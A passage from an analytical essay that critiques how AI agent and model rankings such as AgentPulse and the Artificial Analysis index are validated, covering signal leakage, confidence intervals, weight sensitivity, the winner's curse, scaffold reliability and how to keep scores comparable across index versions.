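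A better solution is to test the index against an outcome that shares no source with any of its signals, so nothing has to be removed. Gao and colleagues suggest surveying developers' preferences. This would be much stronger evidence, especially if the survey asked which tools people had kept using after trying several, since a question about favourites would partly measure fame. The survey would still need a popularity baseline, and it would cost far more than downloading star counts.

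Makers who can't afford a survey could test the index against several outcomes from different sources, removing different components from it each time. Each component would then be in at least one test, although no test would cover the whole index. They should publish the reduced formula and its ranking beside each result. If the reduced version predicts well and nobody can show that the other components help, they have a good reason to publish it as the index.

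## A worked check of the AgentPulse validation

Gao and colleagues had no outside measure of how good each agent is, so they tested AgentPulse against three measures of popularity among programmers. These were GitHub stars, VS Code installs and the number of questions about each agent on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. They removed the adoption and ecosystem factors and rescaled the other two weights to add up to 1:

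Reduced index = 0.636 B + 0.364 S

AgentPulse then compared the reduced index with each outcome across the 35 agents for which it found a public GitHub repository. The rank correlation was 0.52 with stars, 0.49 with Stack Overflow questions and 0.44 with installs. Benchmarks alone correlated with stars at 0.40, and sentiment alone at 0.31.

Gao and colleagues avoided several of the leaks described earlier. They removed contributor counts and issue records along with stars, kept the original ratio between the remaining weights, and excluded agents without a repository instead of assigning them zero stars. They also published the results for each factor alone, so readers can see where the 0.52 comes from.

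*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) reports that the correlation with stars stays between 0.48 and 0.56 when any one agent is dropped. This shows that no single agent accounts for the correlation, but it doesn't show that the estimate is precise, because each check removes only one of the 35 agents. The standard error of the correlation is about 0.13, and even with an error that large, the leave-one-out correlations would typically vary by only 0.13 / √34 ≈ 0.02.

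### Whether sentiment adds anything

Benchmarks alone reach 0.40, and adding sentiment raises this to 0.52. The same later paper presents the 0.52 as confirmation that AgentPulse captures something beyond benchmarks, but the relevant figure is the gain of 0.12. If the two factors have equal spread and correlate at 0.27, as they do across all 50 agents, a gain at least this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten.

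The gain is also bigger than the other published figures suggest. With the same 0.27, the best possible weighted sum of the two factors' ranks would correlate with stars at about 0.45. The 0.52 is still possible, because the reduced index adds scores rather than ranks and the two factors may be less correlated among these 35 agents. Anyone rerunning the test should publish that correlation too.

### How uncertain the correlations are

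An approximate 95% interval for a rank correlation comes from the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the errors are closer to a normal distribution:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)), with a margin of 1.96 × √(1.06 / (n − 3))

For ρ = 0.52 and n = 35, z is 0.576 and the margin is 0.357, so the interval for z is about 0.220 to 0.933. Converting these limits back to correlations gives an interval of 0.22 to 0.73 for ρ. The reduced index would account for about 5% of the variation in agents' star ranks at the bottom of that range and about 53% at the top.

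The uncertainty is much greater for the 11 agents with SWE-bench scores. Gao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between the composite and benchmark rankings of these agents, with 22 of the 55 pairs in opposite orders. The interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.7, so the two rankings might agree fairly well or tend to disagree in a larger group of similar agents.

Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025) warn in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* that common approximations like this one can be inaccurate. The 1.06 comes from a formula that assumes normally distributed data, and tied values change the true margin. Their method estimates the margin from the data and allows for ties, which would suit AgentPulse because many of its agents share a benchmark factor of 0.5.

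Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real correlation. Gao and colleagues estimate the power of their tests at more than 0.90 with 35 agents and 0.38 with 11. Both figures fit a true correlation of about 0.52, the value they observed. If the true correlation were 0.30, the test with 35 agents would detect it only about 40% of the time.

### Weaker results from the released data

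AgentPulse's *Data and Code Release* includes a script that repeats the test on data from 20 April 2026, the month the original paper appeared. Its results are lower for all three outcomes (approximate 95% intervals in brackets):

| Outcome | Paper, 35 agents | Released data, 34 agents |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | 0.52 (0.22 to 0.73) | 0.43 (0.10 to 0.68) |
| Stack Overflow questions | 0.49 (0.18 to 0.71) | 0.18 (−0.18 to 0.49) |
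| VS Code installs | 0.44 (0.11 to 0.68) | 0.42 (0.08 to 0.67) |

The correlation with stars is still statistically significant, but the one with Stack Overflow questions is not (p = 0.32). The release notes attribute the lower correlation with stars to the date of the data, which may be right. The missing 35th agent can't explain the whole drop, since dropping any one agent from the original sample left the correlation at 0.48 or higher.

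According to the notes, the Stack Overflow discrepancy comes from ambiguous tags. The "cursor" tag, for example, covers both the coding tool and the mouse pointer on web pages, and the released counts were made without the stricter filter used for the original result. This is plausible, but one ambiguous tag is not enough to explain the gap. Moving one agent from the bottom of a list of 34 to the top changes the correlation by at most about 0.17, little more than half of the difference between 0.49 and 0.18. The filter would have to change the counts of several agents, which is possible because Continue and Bolt are also named after ordinary words.

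It isn't clear whether Cursor is in the sample. Gao and colleagues list it among the agents with no public repository, which would exclude it. But they also count 11 agents with VS Code installs, both in the full list and among the 35, and name Cursor as one of the 11, which would put it in the sample. The released registry gives each agent's repository, so it should settle this. Until someone reruns the test with filtered question counts and publishes the count for each agent, the Stack Overflow result should carry little weight.

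### GitHub and Stack Overflow text in the sentiment factor

The sentiment factor in the reduced index includes text from GitHub Discussions, the forums attached to GitHub projects. Gao and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to say that the index contains no GitHub-derived signals and that leakage cannot explain its correlation with stars. The sentiment factor also includes text from Stack Overflow, the source of one of the three outcomes.

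GitHub Discussions supplied only 258 of the 15,000 texts (1.7%) and Stack Overflow only 567 (3.8%). Both sites' high credibility weights raise these shares to roughly 2% and 5%, before any adjustment for engagement. Because the sentiment factor averages tone, GitHub text could inflate the correlation with stars only if popular projects attract friendlier discussions there than unpopular ones.

The Stack Overflow leak probably works against the index. In their later paper, Gao and colleagues report that Stack Overflow text is 0.12 points more negative than Bluesky text on the scale from −1 to 1. An agent that prompts many questions will tend to have more of this negative text. If a fifth of its weighted text came from Stack Overflow instead of Bluesky, its reduced index would fall by

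0.2 × 0.12 × 2.5 × 0.364 = 0.022

This would lower its rank on the reduced index while the questions raised its rank on the outcome.

Even a change of 0.022 could reorder agents with no published benchmarks, because they all have B = 0.5 and differ only in sentiment. For example, the OpenAI Agents SDK scores 0.522 on the reduced index and LangGraph scores 0.500. Some agents may also get far more than 2% of their text from GitHub Discussions, but the paper doesn't break the sources down by agent.

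Someone could settle the matter by removing all text from both sites, recalculating sentiment and repeating the three correlations. The current release contains only totals for each agent, so this would require the text-level files listed in an earlier version of AgentPulse's *Data and Code Release*. These include 60,639 texts scored for sentiment, along with 2,090 rows from GitHub Discussions and 571 from Stack Overflow. The earlier version also lists 23,288 rows of other GitHub data, so whoever reruns the test would need to check that none of it affected the sentiment scores.

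### Outcomes from the index's own list

Gao and colleagues say the test shows that some of AgentPulse's factors can predict signals the index doesn't aggregate. Only the reduced index leaves those signals out. In the full index, stars and installs are part of the adoption factor, and Stack Overflow questions are on the list of 18 signals, though the questions appear in none of the published equations.

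If the software follows those equations, the question counts don't enter the reduced index, so this overlap has no effect on the 0.49. If the software uses the counts somewhere in the sentiment factor, the leak could be large. The release includes the scoring code, so anyone can check which is true without new data.

The three outcomes also provide less independent support than they seem to. Gao and colleagues say the result replicates across them, but all three tests use the same agents and the same reduced index, so if fame inflates one correlation, it probably inflates the others.

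### Agents without published benchmarks

The default benchmark score of 0.5 could be a much bigger problem. If well-known agents are more likely to have published scores, and those scores are mostly above 50%, a high benchmark factor may partly reflect the agent's prominence. All four coding agents with published benchmark factors are above the default, from Cline at 0.565 to Claude Code at 0.824.

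Suppose 10 of the 35 agents had published scores averaging above 0.5, the other 25 had the default score, and benchmark scores among the 10 were unrelated to stars. If the tested agents still ranked an average of about nine places higher on stars than the untested ones, the benchmark factor would correlate with stars at 0.40, the full correlation published for benchmarks alone.

The real effect may well be smaller. LangGraph has one of the higher published adoption factors but no benchmark scores, and agents like it lower the correlation. The paper doesn't report how many of the 35 agents have a score on any of the five benchmarks, so the effect is hard to estimate from the published results.

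A simple check using the released benchmark data would be to replace each agent's benchmark factor with 1 if the agent has any published score and 0 if it has none, then correlate this with stars. If the result is close to the correlation for the actual scores, the scores probably add little. A second check would use only the agents with published scores. But with ten agents, a correlation of 0.40 would have an interval from about −0.3 to 0.8, so only the first check is likely to be informative.

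### VS Code installs

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the installs result rests on limited data, because 24 of the 35 agents have no installs. These agents all tie for last place, so even a perfect index could only reach a correlation of about 0.82. More importantly, about 95% of the variation in install ranks is between agents with installs and agents without, so differences in the size of agents' user bases hardly affect the result.

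If the 11 agents with installs ranked an average of about ten places higher on the reduced index than the other 24, that alone would produce the reported 0.44. They might rank higher because VS Code extensions are mostly coding tools and two of the five benchmarks test coding. A programming library often has neither an extension nor a benchmark score, so it gets zero installs and a benchmark factor of 0.5. The test may therefore be detecting which agents are coding tools.

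Ranking only the 11 agents by installs would remove this effect, and the released installs table has the counts. But even if the correlation stayed at 0.44, its confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.8. The released data can show that the original result depends on the zeros, but with only 11 agents we can't determine whether the index predicts installs among tools that have an extension.

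### From the reduced index to the published ranking

The published ranking uses four factors to rank 50 agents on how they perform in deployment. The test compared a reduced index, built from two of those factors, with the popularity of 35 of the agents. Adding the other two factors can reverse the order of important agents. The reduced index puts OpenHands (0.713) well ahead of Cline (0.558), but the published ranking puts Cline ahead, by 0.585 to 0.530. A successful test of the reduced index is therefore not evidence for the published ranking.

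The result may not carry over to the other 15 agents either. Across all 50, adoption correlates with benchmarks at 0.05 and with sentiment at −0.29. If benchmarks and sentiment have equal spread, the reduced index would correlate with adoption at about −0.09. To fit a correlation of about 0.5 among the 35, the 15 agents without repositories would have to rank, on average, roughly a dozen places above the 35 on the reduced index. This is possible because AgentPulse gives strong closed products no credit for adoption, but the positive relationship would then appear only when those products are left out.

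The excluded systems include OpenAI Codex, which had a public repository that was missing from AgentPulse's records. The repository had more than 63,000 stars, and Codex would have scored 0.717 on the reduced index, so including it would probably have raised the correlation with stars slightly.

Popularity is also a poor stand-in for some of the qualities AgentPulse is supposed to capture, such as whether an agent is reliable, well maintained and trusted by developers. Stars can't show whether an agent is reliable, and a Stack Overflow question may mean that someone is stuck. Gao and colleagues call question volume a sign of "developer-friction", which makes it odd evidence of quality, although it is reasonable evidence of use.

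The tests on the 11 agents with SWE-bench scores don't validate AgentPulse. The benchmark factor correlates with SWE-bench at 0.95, but SWE-bench is one of the five benchmarks it averages, so a high correlation is expected. For an agent whose only published score is on SWE-bench, the two numbers are identical. Comparing the factor with a coding benchmark outside the five would be a real test. The low correlation between the composite and benchmark rankings isn't evidence for the composite, since a randomly ordered list would also have a low correlation with the benchmarks.

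Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the full composite, and the developer survey they propose would be a way to do it.

### Tests that could count against AgentPulse

AgentPulse also names two results that would falsify its central hypothesis, that combining several signals captures something useful beyond benchmarks. One is the survey result mentioned earlier, a correlation above 0.9 between developers' choices and benchmark scores alone. The other is a failure to replicate the main result on a new list of agents.

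The survey threshold is too easy for AgentPulse to pass. Surveys and benchmarks both contain measurement error, which lowers the correlation between them. Suppose two runs of the survey would correlate at 0.8, as would two runs of the benchmarks. If developers chose tools entirely by ability and the benchmarks measured only ability, the expected correlation between the survey and the benchmarks would still be only √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8, so the hypothesis would pass despite being false.

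A better validation would test whether the full index predicts developers' choices more accurately than benchmarks alone, by a margin set in advance. The number of agents matters as well as the number of respondents. Surveying 10,000 developers about 11 agents would measure preference for each agent precisely, but the correlation would still be based on 11 points.

The second test is more demanding but needs a definition of failure. A new list would need about 42 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.43, the figure from the released data, and about 90 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.30. A non-significant result from 20 new agents would therefore be weak evidence against AgentPulse. The lower Stack Overflow correlation in the released data is a reason to try the test soon, but it doesn't meet the criterion either, because it comes from nearly the same agents.

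Anyone can test AgentPulse as a forecast of popularity without a survey. The release fixes the index at 20 April 2026, so they can count the stars each project has gained since then and check whether the reduced index predicts those gains better than the April star count does.

Hugging Face publishes another possible outcome measure, each agent's monthly share of the coding-agent traffic on its site. These figures are not among AgentPulse's 18 signals, and they cover Codex and Cursor as well as Claude Code, so they could help test the full index on products that its signals capture poorly. They leave out developers who don't use Hugging Face, and in June 2026 more than a third of the traffic was categorized as "unknown". They also measure use rather than satisfaction, so they could supplement a survey but not replace it.

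## Testing how firm the ranking is and keeping it comparable over time

An index can predict an outcome well and still put some systems in the wrong order. Two systems may swap ranks because the index's makers changed a weight by a few points or drew a different set of test questions. Scores can also change when the makers replace a benchmark, even if the systems stay the same.

### Changing the weights slightly

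The quickest test is to change each weight slightly and count how many places each system moves. This shows whether the ranking depends on small differences in weight that nobody could justify, such as choosing 35% rather than 30%.

Gao and colleagues raised and lowered each of AgentPulse's weights by 10 percentage points, adjusting the other three in proportion, and report that no agent moved more than one place. They also changed two weights at once by 5 points each, in 24 combinations, and report that no agent moved more than two places and no composite score changed by more than 0.025.

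These limits don't fit the scores in the same paper. If a component with weight w and value x gains δ in weight, a system's composite C becomes

C + δ (x − C) / (1 − w)

A system with the same value on every component doesn't move at all, while one with an uneven profile can move a lot. LangGraph's published figures imply an ecosystem factor of 0.935, so raising that factor's weight from 20% to 30% would give it

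0.573 + 0.10 × (0.935 − 0.573) / 0.80 = 0.618

Cline would rise to 0.599 and Claude Code would fall to 0.593. LangGraph would overtake both, and the OpenAI Agents SDK would also pass Claude Code.

The one-place limit could still hold if Gao and colleagues ranked agents only against others in the same category. But the 0.025 limit would still fail, because raising the weights on adoption and ecosystem health by 5 points each would cut OpenAI Codex's composite by 0.054, from 0.464 to 0.410. Gao and colleagues say their release contains the full results, so readers could look there for the cause of the discrepancy.

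### Resampling the data

A bootstrap tests how much a ranking depends on which data the makers happened to collect. It draws a new sample from the observed data with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the scores, and repeats both steps many times.

AgentPulse runs 1,000 bootstrap rounds but resamples only the texts behind the sentiment factor. Every agent in the top 20 had a median composite score within 0.018 of its published score. For at least 18 of the 20, the 95% interval was narrower than the gaps between agents.

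The other 80% of the weight stayed fixed, including the benchmark scores, which also contain sampling error. A score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If this is an agent's only published benchmark, sampling error in that score alone gives its composite a 95% margin of about 0.014, compared with Claude Code's lead of 0.017 over Cline.

A bootstrap also can't detect an error that is the same in every sample. Codex's adoption data is missing, and its adoption factor is zero in all 1,000 rounds. Scoring the missing data as 0.5 would add 0.125 to Codex's composite, about seven times the largest shift in the bootstrap.

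### The winner's curse

Resampling also shows that the top score on a leaderboard is usually too high, for the same reason that the best score among many variants tested on Arena is too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It arises even if every developer enters only one model, nobody tries to game the test, and the questions are kept private.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on SWE-bench Verified, where two of 173 models tied for first at 79.2%. Their method has three steps:

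1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks with replacement and rank all the models on them.

2. Take the winner's score on this draw and subtract the same model's score on all 500 tasks.

3. Average the difference over 5,000 draws and multiply it by √(268/500) = 0.73, because the full test is less noisy than the smaller draws.

The draws are smaller than the full test so that small gaps between models matter less. Two models half a point apart may really be equal, but a full-size bootstrap gives that half-point too much influence over which model wins. Smaller draws have more noise, which reduces that influence.

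Correcting for the estimated overstatement of 0.9 percentage points lowers the leaders' score to 78.3%. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

The same draws show how uncertain the order is. The tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third-placed model did so in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues gave each model an interval containing at least 80% of its ranks across the draws, which ran from 1 to 6 for both leaders. They then grouped models into tiers. Starting from the top, a model joins the current tier if at least one rank lies in its interval and in those of all the models already in the tier. The leading tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 models.

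The 13 models may differ in quality, but 500 tasks can't reliably separate them under this rule. The number 13 also depends on using 80% intervals, and wider ones would probably put more models in the tier. The score correction has stronger support. When Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and checked the winner on the other half, the correction cut the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

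Averaging several benchmarks reduces the noise in an index but doesn't eliminate it. In the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode's 132 tasks, 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science's 70 and 61% on CritPt's 40 hard problems. The choice of tasks in these three evaluations alone could give the model's index score a standard error of up to about 1.3 points. Some of this error cancels when two models take the same tests, but Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be luck.

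### Why more tasks may not be enough

The winner's curse shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tasks, at least when several models are nearly tied. Cutting an overstatement of 0.9 points to 0.3 would therefore take about nine times as many tasks. Even with that many tasks, agent results may not rank the underlying models reliably, because they also depend on the scaffold, or harness, around each model.

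*Agent Evaluation Reliability* separates these sources of variation, using 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. It measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models:

M / (M + T/t + S/s + e/(ts))

M is the variance between models, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. T is the variance that arises because some models do better on particular tasks, S is the equivalent for scaffolds, and e is the remaining error. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and e/(ts) but leaves S/s unchanged.

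Suppose M and S are both 1, T is 2 and e is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is 0.64, and even an infinite number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67. Using 25 tasks and four scaffolds takes the same number of runs and gives a reliability of 0.73.

The study found something similar in real benchmarks, where unlimited extra tasks with the same scaffolds would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Most of the nine benchmarks in its main dataset had only two scaffolds, and none had more than three. Reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models, compared with 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold. An agent leaderboard is therefore more reliable for a buyer choosing between finished products than for someone who plans to put the winning model in different software.

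When ranking models across many kinds of agentic work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. This is compatible with Zhang and Hardt's finding that diverse suites are less stable. They tested whether the ranking survives changes in how much each existing task counts, while this study's projection estimates how well it would hold on new kinds of tasks.

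### Varying every choice at once

Changing one choice at a time misses the effect of combining them. In 2005 Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola proposed treating every debatable choice in an index as uncertain. In the uncertainty analysis, the index's makers list the reasonable options for normalisation, weights, missing data and averaging, calculate the ranking under many combinations, and record the spread of each system's places.

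The sensitivity analysis then finds which choices cause the spread. For each choice, it calculates

Var(E[rank | choice]) / Var(rank)

This formula gives the share of the variation in a system's rank that one design choice explains by itself. Paruolo and colleagues use the same formula to measure a component's influence.

AgentPulse's published factors are enough for a small example with Claude Code, Cline, OpenHands and Codex. It varies the averaging method, the weights and the score for Codex's missing adoption data:

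| Averaging | Weights | First place | Codex, missing adoption = 0 | Codex, missing adoption = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Published | Claude Code | 4th | 2nd |
| Arithmetic | Equal | Cline | 4th | 3rd |
| Geometric | Published | Cline | 4th | 3rd |
| Geometric | Equal | Cline | 4th | 3rd |

The rule for missing data explains 81% of the variation in Codex's rank. The averaging method and the weights explain 3% each, and combinations of choices explain the rest. For Claude Code, the missing-data rule makes no difference. The averaging method, the weights and their combination explain a third each, because Claude Code ranks first only with both the published averaging method and the published weights.

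If the makers had varied only the averaging and the weights, Codex would have come fourth every time, and its place would have looked secure. A ranking can therefore pass several robustness tests and still depend on one untested rule. The full analysis can also miss an important choice if its makers leave it out, and its percentages depend on which options they include. For example, equal weights differ from AgentPulse's by at most 10 points, and testing a wider range of weights would have increased the share due to weights.

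None of these tests can show that the index measures the right thing, because even a ranking based on something irrelevant, such as the length of each agent's name, would pass all of them.

### Nine versions in eleven months

Indices of AI systems need new components often, because models saturate old benchmarks and developers learn to game them. Artificial Analysis has published nine versions of its index since January 2026:

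| Version | Month | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Added GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience and CritPt; removed MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 |
| 4.1 | June | Removed IFBench (following instructions); replaced three agentic tests with newer versions |
| 4.1.1 | August | New AI graders for three evaluations; corrected version of a banking test |
| 4.2 | September | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf; removed GPQA Diamond |
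| 4.3 | September | Replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA; moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 | September | New AI judges for pairwise comparisons, then a new method of fitting Elo ratings |
| 5.0 | October | Added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science; removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR; revised three others |
| 5.0.1 | November | Regraded CritPt |

The index no longer includes any of version 4.0's evaluations in their original form, but revised versions of four of them make up 45% of its current weight.

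At its maximum effort setting, Claude Opus 4.8 lost almost a third of its score between May and October 2026 because the tests became harder. When Anthropic released the model on 28 May, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 61.4 under version 4.0, 1.2 points ahead of GPT-5.5. When version 4.1 came out on 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 56, one point ahead of GPT-5.5. By 25 October its score was 42, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Opus 4.8 (Max)*, the Portuguese page for the model.

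Comparing scores across versions of an index can make progress look like decline. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first in August with 63, while its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, led a later version in October with 58. Version 4.1.1, which replaced the graders, changed most models' scores by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7, enough to change its rank when scores are close.

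New tests change the gaps between models as well as their scores, so subtracting a constant from the old scores wouldn't make them comparable with the new ones. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5.

There are good reasons to accept this disruption. A stable index of saturated, leaked benchmarks would be easier to compare over time but would provide little information about current models. Artificial Analysis says it held back updates to keep its index stable during major model launches, then decided in September that the field was moving too fast to wait. It has also increased the weight of tests with private questions or answers, from about 20% in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5.

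### Keeping scores comparable

An index can keep old scores from drifting by freezing them. Elo ratings are relative, so adding a new model can change the ratings of models already on the list. For its own index, Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating on the day it adds the model. But later comparisons then can't correct a rating that started too high or too low.

Another way to keep ratings comparable over time is to use an anchor, a fixed point against which the other ratings are measured. AA-Briefcase sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000, and Epoch AI similarly fixes two models' scores on its own scale. Moving an anchor changes every rating even if the models stay the same. Claude Opus 4.8's rating on GDPval-AA fell from 1,890 in May to 1,638 in June, when Artificial Analysis set human performance at 1000 and revised the test. Its lead over GPT-5.5 changed much less,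 from 121 points to 107.

To connect two versions of an index, the makers need an overlapping run, in which they score the same models under both. Suppose model P gets 60 on the old version and 45 on the new one, while Q gets 50 and 30. A straight line through these points is

new score = 1.5 × old score − 45

A retired model with an old score of 56 would get an estimated 39. With dozens of models, the points won't lie exactly on a line, and their distance from it shows which models do relatively better under the new version. Raschka more cautiously lists scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 side by side with their dates, and enters "N/A" where a model has no version 5.0 score.

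A fitted scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index extends the same idea to many tests at once, so adding a harder test doesn't lower every model's score. Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index for this purpose alongside version 5. Its *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index to chart capability over time and keeps the Intelligence Index for comparing current models. In late November, Artificial Analysis' English page for *Claude Opus 4.8* had a Progress Index section but no Intelligence Index score.

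A blogger writing as datamager built a similar scale from four generations of Artificial Analysis data, with older models as anchors. The method freezes old scores, so the fact that they didn't change when new benchmarks were added isn't evidence of accuracy. Re-measuring old models on a new set of tests gave scores within 1% of the originals, which is a better sign, though the blogger hasn't released the code.

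A scale can also keep models in the right order while getting the distances between them wrong. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used benchmark scores to estimate how fast the price of AI services has fallen at constant quality. The main estimate was 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks that showed signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of models (the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.998), but it moved the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the main estimate. Anyone who uses an index to measure the speed of progress therefore needs to test the distances as well as the order.

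### What to publish beside a rank

Readers need enough information to see why a system has its rank and how easily it could lose it. For Claude Code in AgentPulse, an entry could look like this:

| Information | Entry for Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Component scores | Benchmarks 0.824, adoption 0.368, sentiment 0.580, ecosystem health about 0.53 |
| Coverage | Which of the 14 signals in the formula have observed values, including how many of the five benchmarks |
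| Interval or tier | Same tier as Cline, because sampling error could exceed the 0.017 gap |
| Version and date | Original formula, April 2026 |
| Ranks under rival rules | First of the four coding agents as published; second to Cline with equal weights, a geometric mean or both |

The paper doesn't give coverage figures, but its authors could add them from their own data. The version should also specify the system under test, including the model's effort setting and scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, and this 23-point difference is larger than the gap between many rival models.

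When two systems have similar scores, the probability that one is better than the other is more useful than a separate interval for each. Epoch AI's new statistical model allows this direct comparison, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

Makers should also keep a downloadable copy of every version's scores. To reconstruct Artificial Analysis's older rankings, datamager had to use the Internet Archive.

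The ranking should show where the data can't separate systems. For example, the 13 models in SWE-bench Verified's leading tier could appear alphabetically under one heading, with their scores beside them. Developers would lose the chance to advertise first place, but a buyer could then compare the 13 models on price or speed.
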